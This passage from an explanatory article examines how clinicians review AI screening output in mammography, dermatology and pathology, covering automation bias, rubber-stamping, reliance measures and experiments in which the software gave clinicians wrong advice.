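# Clinical judgement after AI screening: who decides, who answers, and when review becomes a rubber stamp

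## What it means for a clinician to decide after software has screened

Hospitals and screening programmes increasingly run software over a patient's images or records before a clinician looks at them. The software sorts, scores, labels or flags the case. The clinician then makes the decision, signs it, and usually answers for it if it proves wrong. These tools are now used on mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and electrocardiograms, among other things. Official principles for medical AI tend to insist that a person has the last word. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's requirement that "the final decision should remain with humans". How much the clinician still decides is disputed, and it depends a good deal on where in the process the software is used.

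### One woman's mammogram

A 58-year-old woman might attend Germany's breast screening programme at a site that uses Vara MG, a commercial AI system. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through 12 such sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A radiographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast. Before any doctor opens them, the software computes a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious they look and compares it with two thresholds. If the score is low, as it is for more than half of all examinations, the software adds a "normal" tag to mark the examination as unsuspicious. If the score is very high, as it is for about 1.5 percent, the software prepares a warning for later use. The remaining examinations get no label.

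Before the radiologist looks at any breast images, the software has scored the examinations and tagged some as normal. Her worklist shows these tags, and one tab groups the normal-tagged examinations so that she can read them faster. Some radiologists read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary viewer for the rest. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis to account for it.

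The first radiologist reads the images without any marks on them. If she calls them unsuspicious but the software's score is above the upper threshold, a safety-net alert shows her the suspicious region, and she must accept or reject the alert. A second radiologist reads the same images independently and decides whether to use the AI viewer. If either radiologist finds the images suspicious, they take the case to a consensus conference with a head radiologist. If the conference still considers the case suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound, and a biopsy may follow.

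### Five places to put the software

Other services use different workflows. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) sorts 13 studies into three families of workflow, each with several variants. Sorting workflows by what the clinician can still see and change is more useful for establishing who decides, and gives five positions.

| What the software does | What the clinician still sees | What the clinician can still change |
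|---|---|---|
| Removes cases from human view | Nothing of the removed cases | Nothing, for those patients |
| Orders or labels the queue | Every case, with its place or label | Every decision |
| Shows advice during the reading | Every case, with the advice attached | Every decision, but with no unaided judgement to compare it with |
| Checks the clinician after a first decision | The bare case, then the alert | Her own first decision |
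| Sends a risk score with a referral | The patients who arrive, and their scores | What happens to them, but not who was sent |

In the starkest arrangement, software removes some examinations from human reading. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, compared ordinary reading by two radiologists with a strategy in which radiologists do not read low-risk examinations. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this leaves them about a third of the total to read. In some designs that Sossavi and colleagues describe, a high enough score also triggers a recall with no reader involved. For patients in these low and high bands, the only human judgement is the choice of threshold.

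Using software to order the queue seems less drastic. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes an urban clinic for disadvantaged patients that used a risk score to pick out 525 of 4,145 mammograms and offer those women an immediate reading. A woman with a low score there waits longer, but a radiologist still reads her images. A score can also reduce the number of radiologists who read an examination. In MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, one radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Most examinations therefore lost their second reading, though a radiologist still read every one.

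A radiologist who sees the software's marks while reading keeps all her formal powers, but nobody, including her, can say afterwards what she would have concluded without the marks. Showing her the software's opinion only after she has reached her own avoids this problem. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026) hid the software's opinion until the human readers had finished with all 10,889 women. The software had marked 1,345 women for recall whom the readers had cleared. Readers looked at those again, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers.

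The last position puts the software between one clinician and the next. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial in which women with a negative mammogram but a high AI risk score then had an MRI scan. Skin cancer referrals in parts of the English health service work in a similar way. At the hospital trust studied in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), a general practitioner refers the patient and an algorithm called DERM assesses photographs of the lesion. The hospital dermatologist then meets the patient with the algorithm's diagnosis already in the record, and can examine, biopsy or discharge. She cannot examine a patient who never reaches her, so the trust has another dermatologist review every discharge the algorithm proposes.

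### Authority, control and accountability

When people say that a human is "in the loop", they often conflate authority, control and accountability. Authority is the right to decide, control is the practical ability to decide otherwise, and accountability is answering for the result.

A guideline can easily give clinicians authority over a decision. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and also says that the clinician may be legally accountable for a decision made with AI support. Control is harder to provide than authority or accountability, because it depends on time, skill, information and what happens to people who disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an overseer needs: she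 must know that she may override the system, have trained on cases where its output was wrong, face no career penalty for slowing the work, and see the system's confidence and limits when she decides. It adds that someone should review her agreements with the system as well as her disagreements.

Small details of a workflow can reduce a clinician's control over a decision even when she keeps the authority to make it. According to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the dermatologist who reviewed proposed discharges in an earlier NHS deployment of DERM could overturn any of them. But she worked from clinical notes and smartphone pictures, without the images from a better camera that hospital dermatologists could open. Opacity has a similar effect. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that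 if no human could check the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the product substitutes for the clinician's decision, whatever the vendor calls it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a subtler loss, in which a person remains responsible for the decision while the system shifts her attention and confidence.

Some people have a lot of control over decisions they never sign. Whoever sets a threshold shapes thousands of decisions at once. In Aberdeen, the vendor recommended recalibrating the software before the study began, but the team kept older thresholds because it lacked the time and governance approvals to change them. Those thresholds helped determine which cases came back for a second look, though no reader had chosen them.

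Rubber-stamping is approving the software's output without an examination that could have led to a different decision. A clinician who does this has authority and accountability but no control. Agreement alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since a careful reader will also agree with a good tool most of the time, and telling the two apart requires separate measurements. Speed is a poor sign too. The Aberdeen readers spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the 1,345 cases they looked at again, and they found three of the 11 extra cancers in those quick reviews.

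### Automation bias

A clinician can have the time, the images and the right to disagree, and still accept a wrong output. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants, so that the user adopts its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, credits the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation, where, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag.

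Acting on wrong advice is a commission error. A pilot commits one by shutting down a working engine after a false fire warning. Many electrocardiograms now come with an automated diagnosis, and a doctor makes the same kind of error by signing a wrong one when they would have read the trace correctly on their own. Saadeh and colleagues cite a study in which the automated diagnosis generally helped readers, but a flawed one significantly lowered their accuracy.

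A clinician makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. In the three months that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, DERM rated four lesions as benign that turned out to be cancers, one squamous cell and three basal cell carcinomas. The reviewing dermatologists sent those patients on to the hospital anyway. If they had trusted the benign label and let the discharges stand, they would have made four omission errors, and quite possibly nobody would have known for some time, because a discharge, unlike a false alarm, does not lead to a test that can expose the mistake.

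The strength of the bias depends on the task and the interface, and researchers disagree about some of the likely causes. Gitau lists time pressure among the conditions that make the bias most dangerous, but *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that the evidence on time pressure varies between settings. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that normal tags may put the bias to good use, because a reader who sees the tag is less likely to recall a healthy woman, though this works only when the tag is right.

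### Reading the numbers

Suppose 1,000 women attend a screening unit and 10 of them have breast cancer. This prevalence of 1 percent is realistic. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of screening studies, gives a range of 0.71 to 1.22 percent where researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Sensitivity is the share of the 10 women with cancer who screen positive, and specificity is the share of the other 990 who screen negative.

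HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that sensitivity in MASAI was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent with ordinary double reading, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. At the AI-supported rates, screening the 1,000 women would find about 8 of the 10 cancers, miss 2, and recall about 15 healthy women. About a third of the 23 women recalled would have cancer. Even a drop in specificity to 95 percent would raise the number of false alarms from about 15 to about 50.

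Prevalence matters more than people tend to expect. Earnshaw and colleagues measured a specificity of only 21 percent for DERM among skin lesions sent to a pathologist, but 46.5 percent of its positive results were correct because about four in ten of those lesions were cancers. Dermatologists had already selected the lesions for biopsy, so the figure does not describe DERM's performance across all referrals. A test with the same specificity would recall 782 of the 990 healthy women in the mammography example.

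Low prevalence also makes rubber-stamping very hard to spot. Someone who marked all 1,000 mammograms normal without opening one would be right 990 times. In the German study, doctors confirmed 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. That count excludes any cancer that everyone missed. A radiologist could approve thousands of those tags without looking at the images and still have a good record.

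Double reading is the older protection against misses. Two readers interpret each image independently, and if either suspects cancer, a conference or a third reader decides. If each reader misses 3 cancers in 10 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer about 9 times in 100 (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, shared misses are more common because a faint tumour is hard for any reader to see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* puts detection in the German programme at about 70 percent despite double reading. Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports 43.7 percent for a single first reader, based on 39 months of follow-up of British women.

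The expected benefit of double reading assumes that the two readers judge independently, and a label shown to both weakens that independence. In the German study, both readers used the AI viewer for 107,769 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. If the software wrongly tagged one of those women as normal, both of her readers could see that tag.

### Protection or blame

One view is that keeping a clinician in the process protects patients. The four skin cancers are evidence for this, as are 20 of the 45 cancers in the German study, which were found even though at least one reader was using the software that had tagged them normal. Pathologists interviewed for *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* wanted software to return unusual cases to specialists for the same reason. Other participants in that study argued that insisting on a human for everything also harms patients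 when a service is overstretched.

The opposing view is that the clinician mainly absorbs blame. Lawton and colleagues coined "liability sink" for a doctor who takes on the legal consequences of a recommendation she had little power to shape. Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust, and in the paper's declaration of interests he lists himself as a potential liability sink. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected a doctor who had trusted the machine to be blamed for a patient's suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

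These views lead to different predictions. If clinicians protect patients, they should overrule wrong outputs much more often than right ones, and patients should do better with the review than without it. If clinicians mainly absorb blame, they should accept wrong outputs about as often as right ones, and complaints should be directed at whoever signed. Both views could be partly true of the same clinic. For example, a dermatologist who catches four cancers may still be held responsible for a fifth that she had no fair chance of seeing.

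## How judgement can be told apart from deference

The rate at which doctors accept a tool's outputs cannot show whether they are using their own judgement or deferring to the tool, because it leaves out how often the tool was right. If they accept 98 percent of outputs, a critic can call it rubber-stamping and the vendor can call it proof of a good tool.

### Three reviewers

Suppose software gives a yes-or-no answer on each of 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always corrects it, while overriding a right one always introduces an error. Three reviewers check the same 1,000 answers.

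| Reviewer | Wrong answers overridden (of 100) | Right answers overridden (of 900) | Agreement with the software | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| B examines the cases | 60 | 30 | 91% | 93% |
| C overrides 90 cases at random | 9 | 81 | 91% | 82.8% |

B and C agree with the software equally often, yet B improves on it and C does more harm than if he had approved everything unseen. A low agreement rate does not prove judgement either. A reviewer who overrode 300 cases at random would agree with the software 70 percent of the time and be right in 66 percent of cases. A flawless reviewer would agree with this software in exactly 900 cases, and 99 percent of the time with software that erred once in 100 cases.

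The general rule needs three quantities. Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right answers that she overturns. The software is right in a share 1 − e of cases, and she leaves 1 − f of those alone. She also rescues a share c of the errors. So:

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ec

Without her, accuracy would be 1 − e, so her review raises accuracy only if ec > (1 − e)f, or equivalently c/f > (1 − e)/e. When the software errs in 10 percent of cases, she must catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overturns right answers. For B, this ratio is 18.

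If B works exactly as before but with better software, wrong in only 1 percent of cases, then of 1,000 cases she catches 6 of the 10 errors and overturns 33 of the 990 right answers, leaving 963 correct. Accuracy falls from 99 percent without her review to 96.3 percent with it, even though she is as careful as she was. Her break-even point is a software error rate of about one in 19, and below that rate her review lowers accuracy.

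Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows the software from how well she chooses when to follow it. They count only cases where her own answer would have differed from the software's, and compare her with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. If we assume for simplicity that the ideal reviewer never errs, then with only 90 overrides she would correct 90 of the software's errors and reach 99 percent. B and C each lose one point by overriding too seldom. B loses another 6 points by overriding some of the wrong cases, and C loses another 16.2 in the same way.

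### When a missed disease costs more

Accuracy gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight, but few patients would. Suppose one missed cancer does as much harm as K false alarms. Suppose also that, in the example of B with the better software, all ten software errors are missed cancers and the 33 answers she wrongly overturns all concern healthy women. Her review then finds six of the missed cancers but causes 33 unnecessary recalls. It lowers accuracy, but does more good than harm if K is greater than 5.5. In symbols, ecK must exceed (1 − e)f.

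The second look in Aberdeen, where readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, passes this test if a missed cancer is worse than four needless recalls. It matters, though, whether the errors are false alarms or missed cancers. If the software's ten errors were false alarms and B's 33 were cancers she had wrongly dismissed, she would be missing 33 cancers to spare six women a recall. To know whether review helps, a service has to count catches and spoiled answers separately for positive and negative outputs. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs for a similar reason, since a bare count of errors treats every error alike.

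### Shared errors and rare errors

The share of the software's errors that a reviewer catches depends on which mistakes the software makes as well as on her skill. Suppose a radiologist working alone gets 850 of the 1,000 cases right. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, she will be right in about 85 of the 100 cases it gets wrong, and could in principle correct all 85. But if both tend to miss the same faint tumours, she might be right in only 40 of those 100 cases and in 810 of the other 900. Her overall accuracy is still 85 percent, but the errors they share have risen from 15 to 60. She may not catch those 60 even if she looks harder, and her agreement with the software will look like confirmation. A somewhat less accurate tool that makes different mistakes could be more useful to her.

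Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. People who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The usual explanation is that after a long run of empty images, searchers expect to find nothing, so they give up sooner and want more evidence before they report anything. At the German study's rate of one confirmed cancer per 5,800 examinations tagged normal, a radiologist who read 3,000 such examinations a year would encounter a cancer among them roughly once every two years.

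So c probably falls as the software improves, and f may fall with it as the reviewer intervenes less. If B intervenes less, catching only 3 of the 10 errors and overturning only 10 of the 990 right answers, her accuracy rises from 96.3 to 98.3 percent. Judged by accuracy alone, she has improved, even though the errors she lets through have risen from four to seven.

In automation research, complacency means checking a system less than the task requires. Attention-based accounts hold that people have limited attention and several things to do, so they give the least attention to whatever seldom needs it. Competing tasks can't fully explain the problem, since *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that people also show automation bias when they have only one task, possibly because checking the output is hard work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe people weighing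 the effort of checking against its benefit. People are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake could embarrass them in front of their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Clinicians may not check everything even when the stakes are high, because the expected benefit of a single check is the stake multiplied by the chance of an error, and that chance may be one in several thousand.

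*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument that this kind of supervision asks too much of people. It concerns industrial plants and cockpits, where engineers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch for faults. Drawing on earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge held that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators were traditionally made to keep a log to hold their attention, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a doctor can tick a box to confirm she has reviewed a case without having thought about it.

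Bainbridge's deeper objection was that a plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer considers more factors and works faster than a person can, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". This applies only in part to a radiologist, who can read the images herself without retracing the software's steps. It would apply much more fully to a doctor given a risk score computed from hundreds of entries in a patient's record.

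### When deferring makes sense

Even an attentive clinician may do best to defer to the software. Suppose the software is right in 99 percent of yes-or-no cases, a clinician working alone is right in 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree in about 108, and the software will be right in about 99 of those. When they disagree, she should change her answer unless something about the case suggests that it is one of the nine in which she is right.

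Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, recommend "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians should trust a tool according to how well they perform compared with it. Ten studies in their review examined how expertise affects clinicians' use of advice. Five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Experts usually have less to gain from advice, so some reluctance is reasonable. But in individual cases, clinicians often could not tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

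A doctor who always defers to the software because it is better than she is may be serving her patients well. She is also rubber-stamping if nothing in the images could have changed her mind. In that case, the real decision was to rely on the software, and the hospital probably made it before she came on shift.

### Measures of reliance

Agreement remains the most common measure of what clinicians do with advice. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, of which 18 measured clinicians' actions. Eight of the 18 measured agreement, seven measured switching, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions people changed to match the system, divided by the number on which they first disagreed with it. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one therefore raises the fraction as much as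 switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

A better measure counts only the errors that wrong advice causes. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, warned that research showing better overall performance often overlooks the new errors that decision support can introduce. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

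The measured rate of deference depends heavily on which cases are counted. For her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) gave 26 general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each, with wrong advice in 30 percent of them. The doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2 percent of all 520 cases, or about 27 times. But only 156 cases came with wrong advice, and the doctors were right about half the time before seeing any advice, so they started with a right answer in perhaps 79 of those. If all 27 changes followed wrong advice, doctors who started with a right answer and then saw wrong advice switched to a wrong answer about one time in three.

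Counting these changes also requires an unaided answer for comparison, which can mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in each image without AI, then again two weeks later with AI support. In 38 of 560 assessments, their estimates moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate. Some of those changes could be ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who judges the same image twice will not always give the same figure.

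For estimates on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent, sees the software's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has a weight of 0.5. The weight does not measure whether the move made her more accurate, and it is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate.

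Two newer measures, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the 22 studies they reviewed, account for whether the person or the software was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that she corrected when the software was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct initial answers that she kept when the software was wrong. Someone who always defers to the software scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Good judgement should produce high scores on both.

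Neither measure records anything when the person and the software start from the same answer, even if both are wrong. A radiologist whose first answer matches the software's in 60 of its 100 errors could still score a perfect 1 for self-reliance by keeping her own answer in the other 40. Twenty of the 22 studies also had people answer before they saw the advice. A doctor who answers first has already done the examination that rubber-stamping leaves out, so her behaviour is weak evidence about a clinic where the label appears first. Twenty of the studies recruited novices rather than specialists or experienced AI users.

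Software can easily log how long a doctor spends reading images. If she approves four images in less time than it takes to open them, she did not examine them. A longer time proves little, because she may have been on the telephone. A short time may reflect expert pattern recognition, as it did in Aberdeen, where quick reviews found cancers. Eye tracking also records where on an image she looked. If her gaze never came near the tumour, she did not examine that part of the image closely. But people can look straight at something and fail to recognise it, and a recording of her gaze cannot establish whether she would have been prepared to disagree with the AI.

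Planted test cases come closest to measuring c and f directly. Someone who knows the right answers inserts cases with wrong outputs and records what the reviewer does with them. The main difficulty is deciding how many to plant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying figures from a well-known mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice. The AI in that experiment was simulated, and after ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Such frequent errors give readers good reason to grow suspicious, which a radiologist working through cases tagged normal does not have.

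Planting only a few errors would be more realistic but would give very little data. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. Bainbridge gave another reason to plant few errors, which is that artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust it. A hospital could reduce that risk by telling staff afterwards which errors it had planted. It would also have to keep the planted errors out of patients' records.

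### Five conditions for a real decision

A clinician's review is worth having only if she is more likely to override the software when it is wrong than when it is right. To do that, she needs information that does not come from the software. If she has only the output to go on, she overrides wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, as reviewer C does, and her overrides will on average do harm as long as the software is right more than half the time. A confidence score helps less than it seems to, because a hospital that wanted low-confidence outputs reversed could program the software to reverse them.

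Doctors can only use information they have time to examine. If a proper examination takes two minutes and a doctor has 180 cases in a three-hour session, she can properly examine at most half of them, whatever the protocol requires. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied on the AI more when they had a ten-second countdown.

The doctor must also be competent to judge the case without help. The general practitioners in Goddard's study chose the right prescription only about half the time before they saw any advice, so in many cases they had no right answer to defend. Bainbridge argued that people develop the knowledge needed to take over from a machine only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it works, so a tool that leaves a doctor with less practice may also weaken her ability to overrule it.

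A doctor can spot an error and still sign off on it. If B recognises 60 of 100 errors but dares to contest only 20, her catch rate is 0.2, and noticing the other 40 does not help the patients. She therefore needs to be able to dissent without suffering too much for it. Dissent brings her extra paperwork and an irritated colleague the same day, while the harm from a wrong approval falls mainly on the patient and may not come to light for years. If managers reprimand her whenever an override turns out to be mistaken, she will learn to hold back in doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

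The remaining condition is feedback on outcomes. When B's software improved, her changes began to make its results less accurate. She couldn't have learned this from her daily work, because each of the 33 right answers she overturned could have felt like prudence. Clinicians rarely get this information even in research. None of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed considered giving clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed how their decisions with AI changed over time. The feedback has to cover B's approvals as well as her overrides.

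## Experiments in which the software gives wrong advice

To test how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers either invent the advice and tell the clinicians that it comes from an AI system, or run a real product on old cases and select some that it got wrong. They don't tell the clinicians which cases come with wrong advice.

The measured harm from wrong advice depends on the comparison. Ideally, the same clinicians also judge the same cases without any software. Many experiments instead compare cases with wrong advice to other cases with right advice, or doctors who received some wrong advice to doctors who received only right advice. If right advice helps, the difference includes that benefit and overstates the harm from wrong advice.

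### How much harm wrong advice does

The best-known of these experiments is the mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images, which guides what happens to the patient next. They were shown a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. These invented suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

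When the software suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80 percent of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in 19.8 percent of cases, moderately experienced radiologists in 24.8 percent, and very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, in 45.5 percent.

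The 80 percent is the radiologists' score with right advice, so these figures don't measure a fall from what they could do alone. If the wrong suggestions happened to accompany harder mammograms, part of the fall would have occurred anyway. Some neighbouring BI-RADS categories also lead to the same follow-up, so a wrong category doesn't always mean wrong care.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then diagnosed the same photographs again in a new order, this time with a probability shown for each diagnosis. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, giving the highest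 one to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong diagnosis for three.

With the advice on screen, participants were right on 83 percent of the photographs with right advice and 25 percent of those with wrong advice, a gap of 58 points. Before they saw any advice, they were right on 67 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the three photographs in the second, so 26 of the 58 points come from the difficulty of the photographs. Right advice then raised accuracy by 16 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 16. A comparison like the one in the mammography experiment would have shown only the total gap of 58 points.

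A loss of 16 points is still serious. On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants started with the right diagnosis 322 times and abandoned it 174 times (54 percent). Ordinary inconsistency explains some of this, since participants also abandoned about 9 percent of their right answers when the advice matched them. Inconsistency is probably more common on hard photographs, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 174 changes.

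Experience seems to protect clinicians less in this study than in the mammography experiment. On the photographs with wrong advice, medical students' accuracy fell from 35 to 17 percent, and that of doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work fell from 56 to 36 percent. The experienced doctors remained more accurate because they knew more to begin with, but they lost about as many percentage points as the students. Hedman and colleagues give these doctors an "automation bias" score of 0.9, where values above 1 mean that the advice misled people. The score is the number of right answers abandoned divided by the number kept, so even at 0.9 the doctors gave up nearly half of their right answers.

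Even so, the made-up software raised overall accuracy from 64 to 75 percent, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Right advice raised accuracy by about 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by about the same amount, so software like this would help as long as it was right more than half the time and people kept reacting to it in the same way. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because participants saw the photographs for the second time immediately after the first, which could have helped on its own. The paper's breakdown of individual answers also implies an accuracy of 78 percent, rather than 83, on the photographs with right advice.

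### Cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the more informative comparison for mammograms. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The readers saw every mark that scored 10 or more, and an eye tracker recorded how they searched the images. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the software missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

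On the 14 cancers that the software missed, median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the software. The readers had already seen the images before the second round, which should, if anything, have made it easier.

False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Median specificity on those 14 mammograms rose from 21 to 39 percent, so a typical reader cleared three of the healthy women without the software and five or six with it. One possible reason is that the software often gave its false alarms low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers would have recalled without AI. The software put three marks on it, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10, and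 only two readers would have recalled the woman after seeing them. The analysis counts those marks as a false alarm, but a reader who was already worried about the same spot could have found a score of 35 reassuring.

In both results, readers called fewer women suspicious, which could also have happened if they had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. The eye tracking is weak evidence against that explanation. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding changes in visual search only where the software was wrong. If the readers had become more reluctant in general, they might have searched the other mammograms differently too.

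However, the changes in gaze were tiny. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. On the false alarms, a fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. It seems unlikely that one fewer fixation made a reader miss four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers probably looked at the tumour but judged it less suspicious because the software had not marked it.

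### Why a missing mark can mislead more than a false one

A reader can check a false mark in seconds because it shows her where to look. When the software marks nothing, she has to search the whole image to check that it was right, as she would have done without it.

A reader also learns from daily work to treat flagged and unflagged women differently. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the software flags 8 of them along with 5 percent of the healthy women. About 50 of its 58 flags are then false, and two of the 942 unflagged women have cancer. The reader soon learns that most flags are false and that an unflagged woman almost never has cancer. Because these expectations are correct, she may be badly prepared for the two cancers the software misses.

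Marks also change how readers divide their attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software has marked the right areas, but a tumour it fails to mark is in the part of the image that now gets less attention.

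The evidence that missing marks do harm is still fairly limited. It comes largely from ten readers, 14 missed cancers and one product, and the readers had little previous experience with AI. False flags can also do harm. Dratsch's radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, although the system could also display a heatmap to check against the image. They had to choose among several grades. The image alone may not settle which grade is right, and a suggestion can then easily sway the choice.

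### Estimates that move towards the software's

When a clinician estimates a quantity, wrong advice can move her estimate partway towards the software's figure without making her abandon her own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the software made the 28 pathology experts more accurate overall, although the reversals described earlier made up about 7 percent of all assessments. The paper cites studies in other medical fields that found between 6 and 11 percent, and a meta-analysis in which wrong decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 percent.

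The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one is given. They fitted a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a weighted average of the pathologist's own first estimate and the software's. The pathologist's first estimate had only slightly more influence than the software's.

This is not obviously a bias. Suppose a pathologist estimates 20 percent, the software estimates 40, and she settles on 30. If the truth is 30, the two errors cancel out, but if it is 20, she has made a correct estimate worse. To do better, she would have to know which case she was in. According to the paper, moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and people usually move only about 30 percent of the way. These pathologists may have been making good use of a good tool, though the same habit made their estimates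 worse when the tool was wrong.

Under time pressure, the pathologists relied on the software more and their estimates ended up further from the truth, but reversals were no more common. More experienced pathologists relied on the software less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But pathologists who felt confident while using the software relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in her final answer may be a poor sign that she reached it herself.

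### Wrong diagnoses in words

A paragraph of medical reasoning is harder to check against the facts than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of how 44 physicians in Pakistan handled flawed reasoning. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional resources. The researchers also offered them recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

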